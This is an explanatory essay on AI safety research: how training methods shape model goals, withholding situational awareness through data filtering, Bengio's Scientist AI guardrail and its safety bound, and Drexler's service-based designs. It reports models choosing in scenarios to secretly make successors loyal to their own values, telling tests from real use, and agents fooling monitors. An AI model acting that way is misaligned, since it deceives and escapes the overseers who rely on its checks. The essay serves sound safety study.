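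The balance between pre-training and reinforcement learning has also been changing. Byrnes warned in 2025 that concern about scheming should grow if reinforcement learning scaled up enough, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes reinforcement learning that uses as much computing as pre-training or more. But Byrnes's most serious warnings are about a future kind of AI that learns as brains do and never imitates text, so evidence from language models can't settle whether those warnings are right.

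Different kinds of training may also shape different parts of a model's behaviour. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) writes that using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol led him to think that the part of a model that talks to users and apologises to them doesn't control the part that writes code. He compares it to a sincere ambassador whose government is secretly preparing for war. This is only an impression, but it would make sense if models learned conversation more from imitation and coding more from reward. A model's account of its own aims would then be a poor guide to how it goes about its work.

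### Separating capability from the training method

Current evidence suggests that goals depend more on the training method than on capability. Training with reward produced a Sokoban player that could plan but knew almost nothing beyond the game, while pre-training gives much more knowledgeable language models no obvious reason to prefer one outcome to another. Capability still matters, because a model has to understand what a grader is before it can aim to score well with one. Models can also acquire goals without reward, because imitation can copy human drives.

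A direct test would begin with base models of several sizes and known training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a small setting of this kind to study whether reinforcement learning builds new procedures or only reweights old ones. They pre-trained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. They knew everything in its pre-training data, so they could check each step it wrote against what it had already learned.

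To test which kinds of training produce goals, researchers could make three copies of each base model. One would continue to predict ordinary text about a set of tasks, one would imitate people's solutions to them, and one would learn the tasks from reward. Researchers would compare checkpoints with equal scores on new tasks. They would then give every copy the same conflicting beliefs about graders and users, make sure the copies had absorbed them equally well, and measure how far each followed the grader.

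If the training method matters most, the copies that learned from reward should follow the grader more than the others at every size, even though their scores are no higher. If capability matters most, copies with equal scores should behave alike, and reward-seeking should rise with scores. Repeating the experiment with the same amount of reinforcement learning spread over more tasks would test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction.

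Another useful test would be to train a fourth copy to imitate only the successful answers of the copy that learned from reward. If this copy also followed the grader, imitation could pass on a goal that reward had created, and a model trained without reinforcement learning could still acquire the goal from another model's outputs.

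## Can situational awareness be prevented by withholding information?

The most direct way to prevent situational awareness would be to keep facts about a system's situation out of its training, because the system can't use knowledge it doesn't have.

### A system that studies only science

In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a design of this kind called STEM AI, for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects, and use tools for inspecting its internal activity to check that it represented nothing else. A model that had learned nothing about people would be much less able to deceive them. Hubinger thought it might also be less likely to become an agent, because learning to model agents may make a system more like an agent itself.

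Such a system could still be very valuable. Hubinger suggests it might work on protein folding, nanotechnology and curing major illnesses, and AlphaFold is already close to this kind of system. But a system that knows only science couldn't run a company, advise a patient or negotiate a contract. It also couldn't do much to make later AI systems safe, since that work requires knowledge of AI and of people. Hubinger worried that it might therefore speed up dangerous technologies without speeding up the research needed to control AI. The restriction could also fail if the system designed a second AI system that isn't confined to science.

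### Removing a subject from the training text

STEM AI depends on developers being able to control what a model learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They filtered the training text, then trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training set. A milder one used a small classifier to readmit harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

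The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing field, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills. The gap lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens from that field. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

But the filtered models did well when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers gave them 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a summary of a biology paper that contained the answer. The models could still use facts they had never learned, so a search tool could make up for much of what filtering had removed. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped the models from using the summaries. No safeguard worked when the researchers both provided the summaries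 and trained the models on the missing subject.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, because a model may need to recognise rudeness to avoid it. Situational awareness depends on both rare and common facts. Few documents describe how a particular company monitors its models, but a large part of the recent web mentions chatbots.

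### Removing or adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues applied a similar filter to text about AI. They trained models of the same size from scratch. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9% of the pre-training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values.

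The unfiltered model chose the harmful action in 45% of the main set of scenarios, compared with 31% for the filtered model. But adding text worked better than removing it. When the researchers kept the original text and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the total, the rate fell to 9%. It fell almost as far on scenarios that the invented documents didn't cover. The difference persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with the added documents.

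Filtering lowered the average score on seven tests of general skill by only about one percentage point, so removing text about AI seems to do little harm to general skill, at least in small models. But Tice and colleagues measured the models' choices and did not test their self-knowledge. They also deliberately left in basic knowledge of AI when filtering, and told the models in the prompt what they were. The experiment therefore shows that text about AI affects behaviour, but it does not show that removing that text prevents situational awareness.

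It also gives a reason not to keep a model completely ignorant. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI system in a high-stakes situation, so the model had little to help it recognise a harmful option. Tice and colleagues still think filtering may be useful for specific material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

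### Models that learned from old books

A more drastic option is to train a model only on text from before electronic computers existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. They built Talkie mainly to study how language models predict events and come up with new ideas.

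Talkie has a "modern twin", which has the same design and used the same amount of computing but learned from web pages. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and number skills, and worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Scanning errors may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models that learned from ordinary machine-read scans reached 30% of the performance of models that learned from human transcriptions of the same texts.

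Talkie can write a little Python, a programming language from the 1990s, if the prompt contains examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs from such models were one line long or small changes to an example.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares the base versions of several models on school science questions and on choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25%.

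| Model | Latest training text | Parameters (billions) | Easy science | Harder science | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie performs about as well as a much smaller model from 2019. It does worse than modern models partly because the questions are written in a modern style. When Luo and colleagues tested it on continuation questions about everyday activities such as cooking, rewritten in old-fashioned prose, Talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B only 54.0%. The limited supply of old text is a more lasting problem, although Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

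These models seem to have very little awareness of what they are. When a user asked Talkie to describe itself in human terms, it described an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied law but never practised. This is weak evidence because the question invited a human answer, but Talkie also described digital computers as people who calculate with their fingers. In *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Landymore quotes Duvenaud as saying that Talkie isn't yet smart enough to work out when its training text ends.

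Even here the filtering was imperfect. Talkie picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to later volumes of a series, which the library had filed under the series' pre-1913 starting date. Such leaks were rare. The version of TypewriterLM with the most post-training produced some correct information about 0.6% of events after 1913, but it did so for only 20% of earlier events, so the test may have missed some leaks.

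### What post-training puts back

Talkie's developers started post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, because ordinary chat transcripts would have taught it what a modern assistant is like. But they also used Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting their model's example answers to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of common words such as "the".

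Most developers teach a model to describe itself as an AI instead of withholding that information. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such statements through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial of being conscious was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the example dialogues used after pre-training. These dialogues contain around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pre-training.

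The habit was also shallow. Most of it disappeared when Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When asked to write its own diary, a post-trained model described an ordinary human day. The models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so leading assistants may well behave differently.

Developers could therefore probably stop a model from calling itself an AI by choosing different dialogues, but the model might still know a lot about AI. Companies also have good reasons to tell a model what it is. An assistant that claimed to be a lawyer from Virginia would mislead its users, and one that didn't know which tools it had couldn't use them. Many products give the model these facts in a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives before the user's first message.

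### Clues that nobody supplies

Even if developers removed every direct statement about a capable system's situation, the system might infer it from other facts, as Carlsmith warned. One possible clue is the model's own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more certain about the next word when reading text they wrote than when reading text by other models, even if all the models are playing a pirate. This difference could help a model work out that it is producing part of the conversation.

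*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes earlier work in which some post-trained models could recognise their own writing but base models could not. It argues that these models really recognise the writing of the Assistant character. The less a character resembled the Assistant, the less often the Assistant claimed that character's text as its own.

Models can also pick up facts about their own training. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models could describe habits they had learned, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, without being trained to do so. Removing obvious signs of a test may not be enough either. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites Needham and colleagues' finding that models could tell tests from real use without explicit markers.

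The models in these studies were probably all trained on text about AI, so the results don't show that a model could discover its situation without such text. Repeating the self-recognition experiments with Talkie would be a better test. Talkie couldn't work out its own cut-off date, which suggests that withholding information can work for models of its ability, but it may stop working as such models improve. Levine and colleagues want to find out whether a model trained only on old text could arrive at later inventions, such as the computing machines Alan Turing described in 1936. A model that could do that would be much more likely to guess that it was a computation itself. STEM AI has the same problem, because the reasoning ability that would make it useful for science would also help it infer what its developers had left out.

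### Where ignorance is practical

Withholding information about AI is most practical when a task has a fixed form and its inputs needn't mention AI. Examples include predicting a protein's shape, forecasting the weather and proving a theorem in a formal language. Developers can inspect what goes into such a system, and knowledge of its situation wouldn't improve its results. Models trained only on old text are also useful for historical research, where modern knowledge would spoil the results.

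Withholding information from a general chat assistant is harder. It can suggest a recipe without knowing how developers test models, but users will call it a chatbot, ask which company made it and paste in articles about AI.

An agent that works on software can learn much about its situation from the task itself. It may find instructions addressed to AI agents among the project's files, the name of the model in a settings file, or a log of its own earlier actions. The experiment with the biology papers suggests that the agent could use such facts even if its training had left them out. Developers could remove these facts from the project, but this might break the software or make the project look artificial, which would be a clue that it was a test. Withholding information is even harder when the agent does AI research, including safety research, because the facts to be withheld are the subject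 of the work.

A more modest aim would be to let a model know that it is an AI but withhold the details of particular tests and monitoring methods. Filtering seems to work best on facts like these, which are precise and appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep filtered knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult. If the database covered monitoring methods, a copy of the model that was helping safety researchers could read about them, while other copies could not. The other copies would also need restrictions on web search wherever the same details were public.

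## Can a predictor be trained so that no goals form in it?

Withholding information can limit what a model knows about its situation, but it doesn't stop goals from forming, since training by reward and training by imitation can both produce them. The most developed attempt to avoid both methods is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposed it with several colleagues in 2025 and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

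The main component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the answer might be 0.05. A weather model such as GraphCast also forecasts without preferring one future to another, but the Predictor would have to cover everything people can express in words, including the behaviour of people and AI agents.

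In 2025 the design was mostly a research plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned it into definitions, requirements and a theorem. The Predictor has to predict what would happen if it gave a certain answer, so it would need a good deal of information about itself and its users, and the design doesn't try to withhold that information. If the design worked, the system would have a lot of knowledge about its situation but no goals.

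### Turning "X" into "A said X"

A language model learns to continue text as its author would. For Scientist AI, developers would first convert the text into statements that are true whether or not its authors were right. They would state only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and record everything else as something somebody said, with the source, place and date. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become "A certain website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat." This also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

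Bengio and colleagues want to keep the Predictor from copying human drives by training it to explain text rather than imitate it. Suppose the training text includes an email in which an employee begs to keep her job. An ordinary language model learns to write such emails, while the Predictor learns that this employee wrote one and has to explain why, perhaps because she needs the money. It must understand her motives, but nothing in its training requires it to write as if it shared them.

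Most text consists of unverified claims, so the Predictor's training data would contain few statements in the factual form outside science and mathematics. Training therefore makes the Predictor estimate whether each claim is true. Whenever the data records that someone wrote X, "X is true" becomes one of the hidden statements (latent variables) that the Predictor uses to explain the record. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other hidden statements, such as that the author was joking.

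Bengio and colleagues expect a good Predictor to retain the information needed to predict the next word of ordinary text, so it could still imitate people if someone asked it to. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests letting the public ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do. Otherwise a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

### Probabilities that the data justify

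The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given all the data and some initial assumptions, called the prior. Suppose a bridge is closed on one day in ten. When it is closed, a certain neighbour says so 80% of the time. When it is open, she wrongly says that it is closed 5% of the time. If she says today that it is closed, the posterior probability that she is right is

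(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

If a second, equally reliable neighbour independently says the same thing, the probability rises to about 0.97, but it stays at 0.64 if they are only repeating what the first one said. This is why the records include sources and dates. A thousand websites that copied one false claim should count for little more than a single website.

Training starts with a random network and reduces a penalty that is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for everything people might say, so the Predictor can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports its best estimate from the data, which may still be wrong, without adjusting the answer to achieve a goal.

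Hard questions may require intermediate steps. The Explainer might propose a proof sketch, for example, and the Predictor would estimate whether each step holds before judging the conclusion. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer need not be neutral, because a misleading argument does little harm if a neutral Predictor checks it.

### Keeping consequences out of the score

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the effects of its outputs. Suppose two programs that forecast fuel shortages match the existing data equally well, but one tends to issue alarming forecasts that come true because they cause panic buying. If developers score the programs on how their forecasts turn out, that program will do better, and further training will strengthen its tendency to cause shortages. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then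 throws the game.

Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive. It scores both programs only against a fixed dataset that developers collected beforehand, so neither program's effect on drivers changes its score. Developers also may not score a predictor on the consequences it expects its answers to have, or choose between saved copies by how well they did after release, such as by keeping the version customers liked best. They may add later events to a new dataset for a later training run, in the same form as any other record.

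The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but training rewards it for estimating those effects accurately, not for causing them.

The formal definition uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart identically. Such training can't favour a predictor for leading to one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

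In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping up and down is an allowed relabelling. If a predictor has this symmetry and pushes the number up at −3, it must push it down equally hard at +3. It therefore can't steer the number towards +5, which would require pushing up from both positions. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they don't analyse.

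The posterior itself provably has the symmetry. A predictor partway through training almost certainly won't have it, because its errors will be lopsided, so the argument requires the symmetry only of the training process.

### What the guardrail withholds

A scaffold filters answers before release. Designers first specify a harmful event. For each answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the event's probability, p, if the answer is released and if nothing is released. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

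LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability to this, but also a 30% probability that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm. If the probability of harm without releasing it is 1%, releasing it raises the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. With any cautious threshold, the scaffold would return "noprediction" instead of the figure.

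The guardrail chooses outputs for their consequences, but it uses a rule that people wrote and can inspect. People also have to specify the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call very difficult and leave unresolved.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if the posterior has no goals, training will stop before the Predictor matches it exactly, and an imperfect Predictor could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing an answer. They prove that, at every step of training,

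probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors are defined using bands of predictors with similar training penalties, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band.

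Suppose at most one in a trillion random predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. Then at most one in a billion is dangerous in each band after training, so the same limit holds for all bands together, which is essentially the whole proof.

The inequality would hold for almost any training method, including reinforcement learning, because C_bad can be as large as needed. It is reassuring only if both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not prove it.

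They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the harm is severe damage to many healthy users. This might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the example only illustrates the scale.

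In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio had similarly compared dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a player has to make 100 of them, random play succeeds with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. But AlphaGo found winning strategies because its training rewarded winning. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is therefore reassuring only if training doesn't lead towards them, which is what a small C_bad would mean.

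### Ten harmful dimensions among ten thousand

An appendix calculates the share of dangerous predictors in an idealised geometric case. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow of length 1 in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question the predictor can answer. The arrow's direction shows how the errors are spread across the questions, and every direction is equally likely. Only m of the dimensions matter for the harm. The predictor counts as dangerous if those m dimensions account for at least a fraction v of the arrow's squared length.

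Their average share is a = m/d. The probability that it reaches v is at most

exp( −(d/2) × [ v ln(v/a) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − a)) ] ).

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 10 of them harm-relevant, and the danger threshold is 0.01. The average share is 0.001, so a dangerous predictor has ten times the average share of its error in the harm-relevant dimensions. The first term in the square brackets is 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.02303. The second is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or −0.00896. Their sum is 0.01407, and multiplying it by 5,000 gives 70.3, so the bound is exp(−70.3), or about 3 in 10³¹.

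A real Predictor would answer far more than 10,000 questions, but that wouldn't necessarily make it safer. With ten million dimensions, 10 of them still harm-relevant, the average share would be one in a million. If the threshold for danger were still ten times the average, the bound would hardly change. The bound shrinks much faster when a harm needs more separate errors. If the harm depended on only one of the 10,000 dimensions, with the same threshold of ten times the average, the bound would be about 1 in 1,100.

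### How training could undo the odds

Real networks don't spread their errors evenly in all directions. The appendix therefore adds three corrections, which in this example make the bound

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − 70.3).

N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, and K₀ measures how far the random starting networks depart from the idealised case. K measures correlations that arise in training. The training process has no direct information about which predictors are dangerous, but it does use features such as the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the penalty. If some of these features happen to be more common in dangerous predictors, training may accidentally increase the share of those predictors, by a factor of at most e^K.

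The table shows the effect of K when the other two corrections are zero.

| Factor by which training favours dangerous predictors | K | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0 | 3 in 10³¹ |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 3 in 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁰ | 46.1 | 3 in 10¹¹ |
| 10³⁰ | 69.1 | about 28% |

Slightly above 70, the bound passes 100% and guarantees nothing.

Even a factor of 10³⁰ is smaller than the effect training had on score-improving behaviour in Byrnes's made-up example of a difficult proof. Bengio and colleagues argue that danger doesn't improve the Predictor's score, so any correlation would be accidental. They expect K to grow in proportion to the number of harm-relevant dimensions, not to the far larger total. But the bound still depends heavily on the ratio of K to that number. With 10 harm-relevant dimensions, a K of 10 gives a bound of about 6 in 10²⁷, while a K of 70 gives almost no protection.

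Errors could plausibly be correlated by accident because one network produces all the answers. If it modelled emotional dependence wrongly, it could underestimate the risk in thousands of conversations. Suppose one predictor in 100 had this flaw, and the flaw caused all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. The chance of making them all would then be 1 in 100 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Shared causes like this also make predictors effectively differ in fewer dimensions. If the 10,000 dimensions behaved like 2,000, with 10 still relevant to harm and the threshold still at 0.01, a predictor would need only twice the average share of harmful error to be dangerous, and the bound would be about 14%.

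The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that correlations stay small. Consequence-invariant training makes this assumption more believable by removing the most obvious reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but does not prove it. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar penalties and checking whether gradients or other features predict which of them are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors in such a group would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. It would also be hard to find untrained networks for comparison, because random networks almost never have penalties as low as trained ones.

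Readers who doubt this assumption can use a simpler result in the paper instead. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe to use behind a guardrail if the posterior would be safe behind the same one. But this result applies in the limit, which no real Predictor will reach.

### A planner hidden in the weights

A predictor might learn to plan internally, as Leela's chess network did, and the planner might have an objective of its own.

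Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to mislead the guardrail repeatedly and consistently. This would either show in the Explainer's reasoning or make the Predictor's answers deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way, which the theorem already covers. Their reply therefore depends on the same assumption about correlations. The hardest case would be a planner that made the Predictor more accurate on most questions and misled it on only a few about safety. Training would then tend to reinforce the planner, and the few safety errors might add very little to the loss.

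### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts affect the events they are about. Suppose a fuel shortage has a 5% chance if the published forecast is 50% or lower, and a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because people panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish.

To deal with this, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a shortage if a forecast of q were published, and looks for a value of q that equals the answer. Here it would find two, and a written rule could make it choose the less harmful one, 5%. If no value matched exactly, it would choose one that came close. The Predictor plays no part in the choice, and training doesn't reward it for either outcome.

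This largely removes the incentive to steer, but the Predictor must accurately predict what would happen if the scaffold published forecasts that it may never publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring this accuracy is an open problem. The scaffold's choice of forecast can also determine whether the shortage happens, so people would need to check its rule for choosing as carefully as they check the Predictor.

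### Beliefs the Predictor can't put into words

Another worry is that an AI system may have information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by requiring the Predictor to explain the data with hidden statements in ordinary language, and people can ask for the probability of each statement. If the Explainer gives a reason that doesn't support the Predictor's conclusion, the probabilities conflict and the training penalty rises.

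Bengio and colleagues accept that some information may exist only in a form the Predictor can't express as a statement. In the talk, Bengio argued that safety doesn't require solving this problem completely because, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor might fail to reveal something but wouldn't give a confident wrong answer to a question that has a definite answer. Future harm is uncertain, but whether its posterior probability lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite answer. If the Predictor's answer to that question is also uncertain, the guardrail can refuse.

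When an audience member asked which part of the project might prove hardest, Bengio said the meanings of the hidden statements might drift. For example, "the patient is safe" could come to mean "nobody has reported a problem". The Predictor's probabilities might then be accurate for the second statement but dangerously misleading about the first. Bengio didn't expect this to happen but couldn't rule it out, and proposed testing for it by comparing how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use such statements.

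### Whether useful systems have to act

In an appendix on "Capability without goal-directedness", Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a competitive AI system must run experiments, ask questions and use tools. They agree that something has to act, but say it needn't be the Predictor. People or a scaffold can search databases and run simulations, then give the Predictor the results as evidence. Training the Predictor on the effects of its own actions would bring back the pressure towards goal-directedness that the design is meant to remove.

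This is a reasonable answer to the claim that useful software must have goals in its weights. It gives little evidence about whether such a system could compete with agents trained by reinforcement learning, because the paper doesn't compare them.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the 2025 proposal, argues that such a system would always lag behind AI that can explore. It adds that telling causes from correlations requires either acting or making assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The Predictor could also learn from other people's experiments, since a report of a randomised drug trial contains causal information. The objection is stronger for new questions that require new experiments. The Predictor could still help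 people choose which experiments to run, but this might be slower than letting an agent explore.

The same critic notes that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer only if the designers' definition of harm covered the likely results.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines an earlier theorem by Bengio and collaborators, which limits the risk that remains when a guardrail rejects any action that a sufficiently plausible theory of the world predicts will cause too much harm. The theorem holds only if the correct theory is among those the system considers. The paper argues that checking this condition for a system with open-ended uses is as hard as checking that the system is safe.

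The 2026 theorem avoids this condition by measuring danger against the posterior rather than the real world. But if the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior won't reflect it, and a predictor that causes it may not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show whether the data are good enough.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also points out that no theorem about training can stop someone from adding a scaffold with harmful goals. The 2026 guarantee explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, which only restrictions on who can use the Predictor, and how, could address.

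Even a scaffold built with good intentions could fail if the Predictor were checking an agent much more capable than itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that such an agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. He said the Predictor would also estimate how reliable its own probabilities were, so the guardrail could reject a question when they were unreliable. This would help only if those reliability estimates were low for questions designed to fool the Predictor.

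*AI Safety (2026)* gives the Predictor a more limited role. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would provide further protection. This seems wiser than relying on the Predictor alone, since the other safeguards could catch some of its mistakes.

### What nobody has built or tested yet

The theorem covers only a single Predictor behind a guardrail, not several interacting Predictors or agents built on a Predictor. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described a planned agent that would ask the Predictor how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal safely, and he expected similar mathematics to provide a guarantee for it. The 2026 paper leaves such agents, and the conditions under which they would be safe, to future work.

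Small risks could also add up. If each answer raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and these increases accumulated over 1,000 answers, a one-in-a-million chance would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk within its limit if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. They leave it to whoever builds a real system to decide how to divide a risk budget across answers.

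The paper also describes what recasting the text must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. It is easy to decide that "Hello!" is something a person said, but harder to decide which scientific measurements are reliable enough to record as facts, and to do this for trillions of words. Occasional mistakes may not matter much, but systematic ones would teach the Predictor false facts in the form it treats as most trustworthy.

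The paper also does not show that the Predictor would perform as well as current models. Its accuracy claims assume enough data and computing power, and depend on other assumptions that still need testing. Bengio expects the Predictor to reuse the network designs, training techniques and raw data of today's models, but the full design calls for training it from scratch. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, whereas a frontier model would cost billions. Critics worry that the Predictor will arrive too late to matter.

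There seem to be no published experiments on a trained Predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured one experimental paper, the study in which language models recognised dropout and noise in their activations. That study tested existing models, but it may matter for the Predictor's design because Bengio and colleagues suggest adding controlled noise during training to weaken accidental correlations. If developers added this noise to the activations, a Predictor might be able to use it to tell training from real use.

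A cheaper first test would be to train an existing language model further on recast text with the Scientist AI objective. Bengio and colleagues think this could provide evidence about safety and accuracy, although the model would start with whatever drives it had already learned from people. Researchers could compare it with a copy given the same amount of ordinary training, using Højmark and colleagues' method to check whether either model adjusted its answers to please a grader.

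## Can separate services do the work of an agent?

Scientist AI is meant to keep one network from having goals, and it leaves people or other programs to act on that network's answers. A proposal by Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, also covers action. He argues that many AI systems with limited jobs could together do anything a single powerful agent could. If so, the possibility claim would hold for very broad capability, not just for specialised work such as predicting protein shapes. Whether such a collection could compete with agents is a separate question.

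### Services that finish a job and stop

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service performs a task for somebody, such as designing a bridge, and then stops. One of his main examples is a translation service. It may need to know a great deal about law, cooking and insults to choose the right words, and it might become better than any human translator, but its job ends when the text is translated. Unlike designs such as STEM AI, which restrict a system's knowledge, Drexler's model limits the tasks it is given.

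Drexler's model is general because one of the services develops new services. If a customer needs something that no existing service provides, the development service builds one that does. This automates AI research, so each generation of tools can help produce the next. In his account no system has to modify itself, just as a factory can make parts for better machines without any machine rebuilding itself. Earlier accounts of runaway AI progress, by contrast, involved an agent that repeatedly rewrote itself.

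Drexler warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, and he left for further study the question of what would keep the whole system from behaving like an agent. He had also expected most systems to be specialised, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, but he still believed that developers could give a general model a narrow role.

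### Separating plans from decisions

That year Drexler described how such roles could fit together in an "open agency". Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several models are prompted with this goal and propose rival plans, and other models look for flaws and compare costs. People choose a plan or ask for new ones. Other systems then carry out small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitors report on progress so people can revise the plan.

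A single agent might keep its plan to itself and resist attempts to change its goal. In an open agency, the plans are documents people can read, and if they decide they want a smaller factory, they can change the prompt. Drexler accepts that a single agent may work better for quick, narrow tasks such as driving. He also notes that an open agency separates roles rather than abilities, so one very capable AI model could fill every role.

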